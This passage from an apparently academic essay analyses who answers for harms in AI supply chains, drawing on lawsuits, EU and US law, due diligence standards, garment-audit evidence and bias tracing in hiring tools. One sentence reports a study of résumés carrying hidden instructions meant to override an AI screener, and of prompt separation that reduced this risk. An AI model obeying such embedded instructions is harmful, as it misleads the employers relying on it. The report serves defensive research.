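*Mobley v. Workday* closely resembles the hiring example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and none of them hired him. He sued Workday for discrimination, although Workday was not the employer. American laws against employment discrimination also apply to an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as one. Mobley argues that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying criteria the employers had set.

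In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. The ruling expanded the case but did not decide whether the software discriminates. Her reasoning could reach the fine-tuner in the hiring example, because the employer delegated much of the screening to its tool. It would be harder to apply to the developer, which supplied a general model and may not have known anyone would use it for hiring. The applicants would also need to connect the penalty for career gaps to a legally protected characteristic, such as sex.

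*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns liability further up the chain. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company that made the app and Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models before starting it. Google later licensed the company's technology and hired the founders back. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker and for assisting the company's wrongdoing.

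The parties reported in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The ruling therefore shows that a claim against an upstream supplier can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, but not that it would win at trial. Google was also an unusual supplier, with much closer ties to the company than a developer has to most of its customers.

The German ruling of June 2026 concerns a company that fills several roles in the supply chain itself. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) reports that a court held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed, describing the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities." A Canadian tribunal had reasoned similarly in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot wrongly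 promised.

Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for Google's AI summaries if it stands. Assuming errors in about 10% of them and 5 trillion searches a year, he calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high because not every search produces a summary. He also accepts that most errors are harmless. The principle is clear enough for companies that speak to the public through AI, but the ruling does not settle how a deployer and an outside developer should share damages, because Google both built the model and published its answers.

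### The links that the law reaches

For the people harmed in the hiring example, the position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Actor | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation contractor | May have to give information to the provider from December 2027 | No specific duty under these bills and cases |
| Compute provider | Liable for a defective service in some cases of injury, but not for unfair rejections | Largely untested |
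| Developer | Must inform firms that build on its model; liable if a defect injures someone | Target of the main bills and of state suits; liability for unfair rejections is doubtful |
| Fine-tuner | Full duties of a provider from December 2027; liable if a defect injures someone | May be liable as the employer's agent |
| Employer | Answers for discrimination now; must oversee the tool from December 2027 | Answers for discrimination |

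The law is therefore strongest where a company puts a product on the market or uses it on someone. It also protects people mainly as consumers, patients or applicants, and data workers are none of these. The AI Act sets standards for the quality of training data, including how people label it, but not for the labellers' pay or working conditions. An annotation contractor may count as a supplier that has to share information with the provider of a high-risk system, but it owes its own workers nothing under that rule. Product liability does not help the workers either, because their harm comes from the work of making the model rather than from a defect in the finished product. They have to rely on employment law and their own lawsuits, or on due diligence laws that make large companies examine their suppliers.

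The liability of compute providers is less clear. The European directive can treat an online service as a component if the product cannot work without it, so a cloud company might be liable if a fault in its service disabled a medical tool and injured a patient. But the service would not be defective if it ran a biased or dangerous model exactly as the customer intended. The AI Act's articles on providers and deployers do not mention compute providers by name, and it is uncertain whether renting out chips makes a firm a supplier under the rule on written agreements. In *Garcia*, the complaint described support from Google that included its technology and its ties to the founders as well as its cloud services, so a company that only rents out computers could argue that its case is different.

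## Due diligence duties and whether they work

A due diligence duty, which requires a company to keep looking for harms linked to its business and to deal with them, can also protect its suppliers' workers. Like Young's duty, it is forward-looking and does not depend on blame. But it falls on particular companies and consists of steps outsiders can check, so a legislature can make it enforceable. A regulator can then fine a company for failing to look, without proving that it caused a particular worker's low pay.

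### Causing, contributing and being linked

Most of these duties are modelled on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The principles set a standard, without creating new law, for every company, whatever its size, based on internationally recognised human rights. This gives due diligence an advantage over liability in the data workers' case. The rights include fair pay, so a piece rate can fall short of the standard even if it is legal and normal for the industry.

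The company first has to find out whom it might harm, partly by asking the people affected. It then acts on the findings, checks whether the action worked, and reports on it. What action it owes depends on how it is involved:

- If it causes a harm, it has to stop the harm and remedy it.
- If it contributes to a harm, it has to end its contribution, help with the remedy, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
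- If it is only directly linked to a harm, through a business partner and its own products or services, it has to try to prevent or reduce the harm.

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton and the consultancy Enodo Rights (2017) point out that a company that is linked to a harm but has not contributed to it owes no remedy. Companies that have contributed therefore have a reason to describe themselves as only linked.

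Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company with too little leverage should build more, for example by training a supplier or working with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing the harm that leaving would do. It may stay with a supplier it cannot replace, but then it has to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm and accept any damage to its reputation or finances.

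A company with thousands of partners cannot examine them all at once, so it starts where harm to people, rather than to the company, would be most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. This ranking could still work against data workers, because low pay is widespread but rarely looks as urgent as a threat to life, and a large company may always have a more severe harm to deal with first.

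### Placing the firms behind the hiring tool

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applies the same scheme to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance covers firms that supply inputs, including annotation and computing power, firms that build AI systems, and firms that use them. All five firms in the hiring example therefore have duties under it. The guidance is voluntary, but governments that back the OECD's standards run offices, called National Contact Points, that handle complaints about companies.

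Two of the OECD's hypothetical cases help to classify the five firms. In one, a company sells software that monitors workers' behaviour and mood to a warehouse operator already fined for union busting. The operator uses it to dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was risky, the safeguards were poor and the customer had a bad record. It would not have contributed if a university had obtained the software for research and then secretly monitored its own staff. In the other case, a developer buys labelled images of skin cancer from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from the job and get no support. The developer is only linked to this harm at first, but it may become a contributor if it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm.

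Ruggie (2016), who wrote the UN principles, stressed that a company's responsibility extends to businesses up and down its value chain. An employer can therefore be linked to data workers it has never heard of. On this reading, the five firms are involved as follows.

| Firm | Data workers' pay and conditions | Unfair rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation contractor | Causes them | Not involved, unless its labels added to the bias |
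| Compute provider | Probably not involved | Linked at most |
| Developer | Linked; contributes if its prices or deadlines push pay down | Linked; contributes if it promotes the model for hiring without testing it |
| Fine-tuner | Linked through the model | Contributes |
| Employer | Linked through the tool | Causes them |

The developer's position in the middle column matters most and is the least certain. The skin cancer case suggests that a developer is merely linked to its contractor's treatment of workers. But the OECD also counts a company as contributing if it gives another firm an incentive to cause harm. A developer that always picks the cheapest bid, on a budget that cannot cover decent pay, gives its contractor such an incentive. The developer's contracts would show whether it is contributing to the harm or merely linked to it.

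The fine-tuner is easier to classify, because it built the tool for hiring, and the OECD lists software for sorting CVs among its examples of high-risk uses. However, a contribution has to be substantial, and it may be hard to establish how much each firm added to the bias. A firm is linked to the harm if only a business relationship connects its product to it, so a firm that disputes its contribution would still have to use its leverage.

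This also leaves the five firms less excuse to wait for one another, because each has its own duty from the start and the OECD states that none should shift its responsibility to another. An outsider, such as the university lab that could audit the tool, has no duty here because due diligence follows business relationships.

In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, says it is disappointed that the final guidance does not identify the many risks of AI to people and the environment. The OECD left them out deliberately so that the guidance would not become outdated. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the UN principles to technology companies, had already published a list of risks from generative AI in 2023, arranged by the human right at stake. A company can use that list alongside the guidance, but the guidance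 lets each company choose its own priorities, which makes it easier for a company to overlook its data workers if it wants to.

### The European directive after the cuts

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns much of this scheme into law. When it entered into force in July 2024, it covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. Large companies were to start complying in 2027, but the EU cut the directive back before any company had to comply.

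Under the amendment that took effect in March 2026, an EU company is covered only if it has more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover. A non-EU company is covered if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Governments have until 26 July 2028 to pass national laws, and Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* gives 26 July 2029 as the compliance date for companies. National regulators will be able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU dropped its common rule on compensation, so whether a worker can sue will depend on national law.

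Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, so the directive will apply to them. It will also apply to SAP, a German company that sells recruitment software. Whether it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic depends on how much of their fast-growing revenue comes from the EU. Mistral, the best-known European developer, has too few employees to be covered. The annotation contractor and the fine-tuner in the hiring example would almost certainly be too small, and so would many employers.

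EUbusiness' *EU to reduce sustainability reporting requirements for companies* reports that EU lawmakers justified the higher thresholds by the greater influence of very large companies. That is reasonable for manufacturing, but the number of employees is a poor measure of influence in AI, where a developer with 3,000 employees can be the main customer of several annotation contractors. If that developer were based in Paris and had €2 billion in turnover, all of it in the EU, the directive would not cover it, though it would cover an American rival with the same staff and European sales.

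The directive also covers a company's own operations and its suppliers, but little of what customers do with its products. A covered developer will have to look into the treatment of its data workers, but not into how employers use its model to reject job applicants. Even for suppliers, the amendment limits how much information a covered company may demand from smaller partners, which could make it harder to ask a contractor about pay.

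Accountancy Europe (2026) notes that member states cannot fill these gaps with stricter national rules on the core duties. However, the amended directive provides for a review of whether to cover companies above the old thresholds again and add those in high-impact sectors. Until 2029, the best evidence on whether such duties work comes from clothing companies, which have checked their suppliers since the 1990s.

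### Codes and audits

After the sweatshop campaigns that Young wrote about, many brands adopted codes of conduct and sent auditors to check whether suppliers followed them. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) studied Nike's records from 1998 to 2005 on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries.

Nike measured working conditions in two ways, and the results conflict. Its most thorough audit took about 48 hours and gave each factory a score out of 100. The 117 factories that went through it twice improved from 64 to 70 on average. But Nike's local staff also graded factories from A to D, using everything they knew about them. Of 763 factories graded more than once, 42% kept the same grade, 36% got worse and 22% improved.

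Suppliers may have learned to prepare their documents for the audit, while local staff saw the actual conditions. Nike's standards also rose over the period, which could have lowered the grades of factories that had not changed. Because Nike monitored all of these suppliers, Locke and colleagues had no unmonitored factories to compare them with. The study shows that years of expensive auditing can leave most factories no better by the company's own judgment, though they might have been worse without it.

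Changes to how factories run seem to have done more for pay and hours. Nike later encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which gives workers more training and more responsibility for quality. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) compared changes over time in more than 300 factories in 11 countries. Adopting the system was associated with a drop of 15 percentage points in violations that mainly concerned wages and working hours, but it had no detectable effect on health and safety.

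By 2013, after visits to more than 120 factories and 700 interviews in 14 countries, Locke was arguing for a mix of private and public regulation. Washington Monthly quotes him as saying that private efforts had improved labour standards "not by much."

Auditing failed badly at Rana Plaza, a factory building in Bangladesh that collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,134 people. The factory had passed a compliance audit only months earlier, according to SPERI, a political economy institute at the University of Sheffield. Such audits mostly checked working conditions and records, not whether the building was sound.

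### Binding agreements and a randomised trial

European clothing companies responded by signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. Companies in the Accord accepted legally binding arbitration (Boudreau 2024, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*). Several American retailers refused to join because of that clause and the unions' role. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead, which grew to 29 companies. Together the two schemes covered 60–70% of the country's clothing industry.

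Unlike an ordinary code, the Accord bound buyers as well as factories. Buyers had to offer suppliers commercial terms that made the repairs affordable, which addressed factory owners' usual excuse that they could not pay for improvements and keep the order. Unions could also enforce the agreement. In January 2018, one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a claim that it had not done enough to get its suppliers' factories repaired. It is hard to say how much safety the binding clause added, because the Accord's factories were not a random sample and the government and the Alliance were inspecting others during the same years.

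The Alliance allowed a much better test of one of its programmes. Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers, but the government rarely enforced the rule. Owners had resisted the rule because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau studied 84 Alliance suppliers that had such a committee, at least on paper. She randomly assigned 41 to have the rule enforced at once and 43 to wait.

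Enforcement began with two days of training for four committee members. The committee then wrote a plan of the activities the law required, and for six months the factory had to send evidence within two or three days of completing each one. The Alliance followed up with calls and visits, some unannounced. A factory that kept failing risked suspension by all 29 companies together.

| Outcome after about five months | Effect of enforcement |
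|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Physical safety and safety awareness | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers seeking care at the factory clinic (62 factories) | Down 15–16% |
| Injuries in the official register | Up slightly, mostly minor ones |
| Wages and employment | No detectable change |
| Job satisfaction | Down slightly |

These gains are modest. If factories' scores follow a bell curve, the improvement in safety would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The rise in registered injuries is probably a good sign, since an active committee encourages workers to report them. Boudreau found no fall in productivity and could rule out a drop of more than about 3%. The committees seem to have worked mainly by improving communication between workers and managers.

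Nearly all the benefit went to factories that were already well managed. The badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. About ten months after the start, when the intensive monitoring had ended, the treated factories still complied better. Their safety was also still better, but by then the difference could have been due to chance. The trial was too small to measure effects on deaths, and none occurred in the 84 factories while it ran.

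The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block it. The trial is therefore good evidence that buyers can get suppliers to obey a law that the state does not enforce. It is weaker evidence about the Accord's binding clause, because the Alliance had no such clause. The trial also did not compare safety committees with ordinary audits.

### Paperwork and departures

Critics of due diligence expect it to fail as auditing has. LeBaron and Lister (2015), in *Benchmarking global supply chains*, argue that audits generally fail to detect or correct abuses, even as companies rely on them more. Re:Structure Lab (2022), a research group that studies forced labour, adds that audits create an "illusion of progress" that displaces better remedies. A company covered by the EU directive could likewise respond with just a policy, a supplier questionnaire and a certificate from an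 auditor whom the supplier pays.

Under the United Nations principles, a company has to check whether its measures work, using feedback from the people affected, and collecting certificates is not enough. But a regulator in Berlin or Dublin will also depend largely on documents, and may find it as hard as any auditor to know what happens in a workplace abroad. The Alliance added a role for workers inside the factory, frequent checks, and a serious penalty. A due diligence law is more likely to work if regulators look for those features.

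Locke's remedy was stronger public regulation. The political scientist Prakash replied that this would be right in an ideal world, but that many governments lack the will or capacity to enforce labour law. The EU directive partly avoids this problem by putting the duty on the buyer, in a country that can enforce it. The directive cannot replace a labour inspectorate, because it covers only workers in a covered company's supply chain.

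The other common objection is that a buyer will find it easier to leave a bad supplier than to help it improve. The buyer's record then looks clean, but the workers lose their jobs or end up making the same goods for a less careful buyer. The UN principles make leaving a last resort for this reason. Locke, Amengual and Mangla also found in *Virtue Out of Necessity?* that buyers did better by solving problems jointly with suppliers than by threatening to cut them off.

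Some threat still seems necessary. Boudreau cites a study of Gap's suppliers in which a failing audit grade improved compliance only when it came with the threat of fewer orders. Her own trial combined help with a threat, and the Alliance often carried out such threats, suspending 179 factories in five and a half years from a supplier base of 600 to 700. She found that enforcement did not reduce employment, but we cannot tell from this what became of the workers in suspended factories.

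Research on Costa Rica, which she also cites, gives some idea of the trade-off. When multinational companies enforced labour standards there, the affected suppliers lost sales and jobs, but their workers earned more and the country benefited overall. That result depends on an economic model, and an average gain does little for workers who were laid off. A fair rule would let a buyer leave only after offering a price that covers the improvements and enough time to make them.

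### What carries over to AI

*Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) compares Nike's early response to its critics with OpenAI's. Nike at first denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. When critics said that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic text for OpenAI, the company replied in part that a subcontractor had managed their pay and mental health. The similarity gives some reason to expect that pressure from buyers could work on annotation contractors as it did on clothing factories.

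Developers may have more leverage than clothing brands. A retailer such as J.C. Penney spread its orders over many suppliers, which could also sell to other brands. Far fewer companies buy data work on the scale of a leading AI developer, so an agreement among a handful of developers might cover a large share of that work. They would have to comply with competition law, but the OECD sees no general conflict between that law and genuine cooperation on working conditions.

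Leverage is much weaker in the opposite direction. An employer that disapproves of how a developer treats data workers has few other developers to turn to, and the OECD accepts that leaving such a supplier may be impossible. It suggests focusing on "control points", the few firms on which many others depend, and checking whether they carry out due diligence themselves. This would save thousands of employers from repeating the same work, but they would all be relying on what a few developers report about themselves. Governments could do more than most customers, and Widder and Wong suggest that they use their purchasing to demand better information.

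Moving the work is also far easier in AI. A clothing company that leaves Bangladesh has to find factories with machines and trained workers elsewhere. An annotation project needs only people with computers and an internet connection, so a developer can move it to another country quickly. This makes the threat to leave more frightening for the contractor and leaving cheaper for the developer, the combination most likely to make developers leave instead of getting problems fixed. Fixes are also less permanent, because a contractor can cut piece rates the day after the developer loses interest, whereas a fire door installed in a clothing factory stays in place.

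The remedies also don't transfer directly. A safety committee needs a shared workplace, and some data workers work alone at home through online platforms. The trial measured safety. It did not test whether buyers can raise pay, and pay is half of the data workers' complaint. But a platform can record every task and how long it took, so a developer could require those records and calculate each worker's hourly earnings. An auditor in a clothing factory has to piece that figure together from paper records that the manager may have prepared for the visit. The platform's records would miss unpaid time spent waiting for tasks, so the developer would still have to ask the workers about it.

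The evidence from the garment industry offers almost no guidance on the unfair rejections of job applicants, because it concerns what buyers can do about their suppliers. An AI developer would be trying to influence thousands of employers that buy its product. Unlike a shirt, that product can also harm people differently depending on who bought it.

The Accord is still the most useful precedent for data work, but it applied to a single country. That made sense because the danger lay in that country's buildings. An agreement on data work would have to bind developers wherever they send the work, or they could escape it by moving their next project to another country.

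## Whether harm can be traced to a link in the chain

A buyer can owe due diligence without anyone proving that it caused a harm. Liability normally does require such proof, and on this point its defenders disagree most sharply with Young's followers. The argument against liability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To hold someone liable for a harm, a court has to trace the harm to that party.
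2. In an AI supply chain, often nobody can do this.
3. Liability therefore leaves many of the harms with nobody to answer for them.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But some legal rules require much less tracing than others, and researchers have traced several faults in hiring tools quite precisely.

### Browne's argument from untraceability

The political theorist Jude Browne develops the argument at book length in *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025). Young had observed that nobody can match particular actions to particular parts of an unjust outcome, and Browne makes this the defining feature of structural injustice. She calls an injustice structural if its causes are too many and too tangled for anyone, at that time and place, to trace it to a party at fault. In the opening chapter, *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, she acknowledges that separating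 structural injustice from liability so sharply goes against current thinking in the field.

In her chapter of the collection she edited with McKeown, Browne leaves traceable wrongs to the liability model. These include trafficking, even though traffickers prey on people whom poverty has made desperate. What remains are "structural actions", the ordinary and legitimate things people do for their own ends. Her example is Rosa, who rents a house in the London suburbs because she works in the centre. Rosa plays a tiny part in a housing market that leaves other people homeless, but nobody could trace a particular person's homelessness to her lease.

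If Rosa were at fault for this, she would also be at fault for thousands of other injustices to which she is just as loosely connected. Browne calls this the liability scale problem and thinks it would make politics impossible. Browne instead gives Rosa an imperfect responsibility, which leaves Rosa to judge which injustices to work on and how much she can do.

Browne also uses traceability to answer Sangiovanni's example of householders who power a torture machine whenever they turn on their lights. Everyone knows which houses feed the machine, so she thinks ordinary liability already covers the case. This reply makes her argument harder to apply to AI, because contracts record who supplied what to the hiring tool, which makes its supply chain look more like the wired houses than the London housing market.

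Whether a harm can be traced can also change over time. Fifty years ago, people could not have traced changes in the climate to their own behaviour. Once scientists established the connection, some of that behaviour became a moral matter, and governments could turn moral expectations into law, for example by banning some uses of plastic. Browne accepts that harms can become less traceable when people hand tasks to neural networks whose workings nobody can follow. She also thinks some injustices may never become traceable, and that people should act on them anyway.

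Browne defines structural injustice as untraceable, so liability cannot apply to it. But how much of the harm from AI is structural in her sense is a factual question that the definition cannot settle.

### Public bodies with lay members

In *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth*, another chapter of the book, Browne calls fault-based rules such as the EU's AI Act vital, but argues that governments give too little thought to AI's wider effects on society. A court can judge whether a self-driving car's safety driver was negligent when the car killed someone, but it is poorly suited to settling which decisions people should keep for themselves.

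Young doubted that states would correct structural injustice, because private interests have so much influence over them. Browne shares this worry, and in *The Regulatory Gift* she describes governments that openly reduce or redirect regulators' work to benefit the companies being regulated, and present this as serving the public. But she thinks only a state can coordinate changes in behaviour on the necessary scale. In *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, she proposes giving lay people a central role in regulators so that the public interest carries more weight there.

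The book's plan for such a body covers its membership and regulatory powers, and borrows features from mini-publics, small groups of citizens who study an issue together. One model is the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016, which considered the country's ban on abortion. Members would also engage in what Browne calls structural speculation, considering how ordinary practices might combine to produce an injustice even if nobody can prove the connection.

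In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac similarly proposes that boards of randomly selected citizens govern the algorithms of large online platforms. He prefers this to ordinary regulation because it would limit the companies' power without giving too much to governments. The bodies Browne proposes would be part of the state, so they could set rules for every employer and developer in a country, but they would depend more on the government of the day.

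In the hiring example, a lay body could order employers to have a person read a random sample of the rejected applications. It could do this without first deciding which of the five firms caused the unfair rejections. It would still need evidence that qualified people were being rejected, and the power to demand data, since the firms hold most of that evidence. A British body would also have to make special arrangements to hear from data workers in Kenya. The most serious weakness is that a government inclined to make regulatory gifts would probably also appoint and fund the new body.

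### Tracing bias in hiring tools

Hiring tools are a good test of whether AI harms can be traced, because they often combine parts from several vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that tracing bias in these tools would be difficult even if every firm cooperated. They reviewed the literature and analysed three laws, from the EU, New York City and Colorado. They ran no experiment, so they explain why tracing might fail but don't measure how often it does.

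They give two familiar reasons, that bias may appear only when the parts work together and that no firm sees the whole system. They add that the firm legally required to correct the bias may not control the part that needs correcting.

A little arithmetic shows how parts that each pass a test can fail together. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if that group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose that one vendor's software filters applications and another's ranks those that remain:

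| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 80% | 68% | 85% |
| Ranking | 50% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Both stages together | 40% | 28.9% | 72% |

Each vendor could truthfully report that its product satisfies the rule, even though the whole tool does not. Anyone with the figures for both stages could see where the women dropped out, so the obstacle here is lack of access to data.

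Harm is harder to trace to one part when it comes from a true interaction between two. Suppose the filter leaves some dates blank when a résumé contains a career gap, and the ranking model treats blank dates as missing experience. Replacing either part would end the unfair rejections, and an investigator would discover this by testing the old and new versions of both parts in all four combinations. The test would identify the cause but not each vendor's share of the harm, because each part was necessary for all of it. Someone would still have to choose how to divide liability. Courts already face that choice when several parties cause an indivisible harm, and joint and several liability is one answer to it.

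Sharma and Molamohammadi are right that no single firm has a full view of the supply chain. Cooperation could still work, though, because the firms could give one auditor access to everything. Their paper also recommends testing the components both separately and together.

Controlled experiments have isolated the effect of particular links in the chain. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models as hiring screeners and compared their decisions on paired applications, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. The later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points. With only one model from 2023, this is thin evidence of a trend across generations, but it shows that the choice of model can change who gets a callback and even reverse the direction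 of the bias.

The way a company sets up the model matters too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models on 14 job descriptions and 210 résumés with a known pattern of qualifications. Some résumés contained instructions meant to override the screening. Clearly separating the rules, the evaluation policy and the résumé text in the prompt reduced the risk these instructions posed from about 96% to below 6%. If a prompt lacks this separation, an investigator could trace the fault to whoever wrote the prompt, though the fault concerns manipulation rather than bias against a group.

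The cause of a harm is sometimes easy to trace, as when software applies fixed age limits. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a finding by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a system had automatically rejected qualified women over 54 and men over 59 in 2020.

Tools in use are harder to study. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined one vendor's recommendations to 156 employers in 11 industries. It found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, and 30.70% of Black applicants had applied to at least one such position. Researchers with a vendor's data can therefore identify the positions where harm occurs. These figures do not establish whether the vendor's algorithm, the employer's requirements or the mix of applicants produced it, but comparing affected and unaffected positions would be a good first step.

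A rejected applicant has no such data. New York City requires employers to publish annual bias audits of their hiring tools, but Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted one. The law places every duty on the employer, and a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Developers have also become less open. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Developers disclosed especially little about their training data and how people use their models after release, both of which someone investigating the hiring tool would need to know.

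An investigator with access to the whole system could probably trace many of these harms, so the claim that nobody can trace them is too strong. Outsiders usually cannot, and each firm's accountability horizon limits how much it can trace alone.

### Rules that need less proof

Lawmakers have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when victims could not be expected to meet it. Hilbert suggests several existing models for AI, and market-share liability could be another. The California Supreme Court adopted it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women, and it caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not show which company's version their mothers had taken.

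| Rule | What still has to be shown | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of defect | The system caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The company, unless it shows that it took adequate care and had no safer reasonable design |
| Market-share liability | The harm came from a product that several companies made | Each maker, in proportion to its sales |
| Superfund, the US law on polluted sites | The company had a specified link to the site, such as sending waste there | Any such company, sometimes for the whole cost |
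| US vaccine injury fund | For the presumption, a listed injury within a set time of vaccination | A fund that a tax on each dose pays for |
| US nuclear insurance | The injury came from a nuclear accident | Operators, through pooled insurance |

Market-share liability fits the hiring tool badly. The makers of DES sold the same drug, so their sales were a fair guide to how much harm each had done. The five firms supplied different things, so the developer's share of the language model market does not measure how much its model contributed to the unfair rejections.

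A presumption of defect fits better because it puts the burden of proof on whoever has the evidence. The EU's new product liability rules already allow a version of it. When five firms are involved, though, a legislature has to decide whose product to presume defective. The fine-tuner is the natural choice, since it assembled the tool and can demand information from its suppliers by contract.

The Superfund approach avoids that choice. Hilbert describes it as making each contributor liable for its share unless the contributor can show otherwise. The law can be harsher, because a company may have to pay for the entire clean-up unless it proves that the damage is divisible. In the hiring tool case, such a rule would give every firm a strong reason to keep records and test its part. It would also apply to the annotation contractor, which has few records and little money, so the rule would need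 an exemption for small contributors.

A pooled fund depends least on tracing harm, because it can pay without identifying who caused it. According to Hilbert, about 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A small charge on every application that a machine screens could pay for a similar fund. But a firm that improved its tool would pay the same charge as one that did not. Lower charges for tools that do well in audits would restore the incentive to improve, but they would also bring back part of the tracing problem, since someone would have to determine how well each tool performs. Hilbert sees such funds as complementing fault-based liability, which seems right.

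He also offers a general scheme for dividing liability, based on the human decisions behind every AI system. It has five layers:

- choosing the objective that the system learns to pursue
- selecting data and training the model
- deploying it for a particular purpose and audience
- giving it instructions as a user
- watching for harm afterwards and responding to it

For each layer, a court would ask whether the decision was attributable to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share that party should bear. The more specifically a party intended the output, the more responsible it is. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the shape of the die, though not how any roll lands, and can be responsible for risks that the shape makes foreseeable.

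The scheme is a useful answer to anyone who thinks AI systems cause harm without human decisions. In the hiring example, it would direct attention to the fine-tuner's use of old hiring decisions and the employer's cut-off. But knowing who made each decision is different from knowing which one caused a rejection. Hilbert adds the presumption and the funds because he recognises this. He is too optimistic about the courts, however, when he writes that one held a company liable for its screening software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge only allowed the claim to continue.

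In her chapter for Browne and McKeown, Browne answers all of these rules by reading Young as holding that every form of tort law, including its rules for multiple wrongdoers, needs some traceable agent. This is true of most of the rules in the table, but they require little tracing. Under Superfund, it is enough to connect a company to the site, without showing which barrel of waste poisoned the water. An AI law could likewise require only a connection to the supply chain, which contracts would usually establish, and leave the firms to argue about which link failed. Browne's argument remains strong for the London housing market, which has no such list of contributors.

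### Hidden causes and lawful causes

Better tracing would help only where the problem is that nobody knows what caused the harm. For Browne, a structural action is both untraceable and legitimate, but actions in AI supply chains often have only one of these features.

The data workers' low pay is the clearest case. Pay is low because contractors compete on price for the developer's limited budget. Making all the contracts public might embarrass the developer into paying more, but it would not give the workers a legal claim if the rate was lawful.

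By contrast, if the fine-tuner knew that its tool penalised career gaps and hid this, it may have broken the law, and a disclosure order could be enough for the applicants to win. If none of the firms knew, disclosure would not help until someone with access had tested the complete system.

The same harm can also move from one class to the other. Suppose an audit traces the unfair rejections to the fine-tuner's training data and the employer's cut-off. A woman who left work to raise a child may then have a claim for indirect sex discrimination. The law does not generally protect people with career gaps as a group, so a man who left work to care for his father may have no claim, even though the tool treated him the same way and the audit fully traced his rejection.

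So the argument from untraceability explains less than it seems to. Liability law doesn't help the data workers or this man because what happened to them is legal, and relaxing the standard of proof cannot change that. They need a new rule, such as a minimum rate for data work or a limit on penalising career gaps. Getting one is a political task of the kind Young and Browne describe. The structural view would be stronger if it relied more on lawful harms, which better auditing cannot remove, than on the difficulty of tracing harm.

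Nobody yet knows how large each class is. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of harms that audits have detected, such as the affected positions in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, get access to every part of the systems involved, and swap the parts one at a time and in combination. With two versions of each part, this takes eight runs for three parts and 32 for five. The results would show how many harms come from a single part, how many come from an interaction, and how many remain unexplained. Lawyers could then count the explained harms in which nobody had broken a rule.

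Such a study would need records of the software version and cut-off used for each decision. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that vendors and employers keep these logs, and note that some may not currently do so. Court records would be a poor substitute, because applicants who never learn that a tool treated them unfairly do not sue. A sample of audited tools would leave out the data workers, so researchers would have to study their pay separately, using contracts and payment records.

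## How duties should scale with power, privilege and capacity

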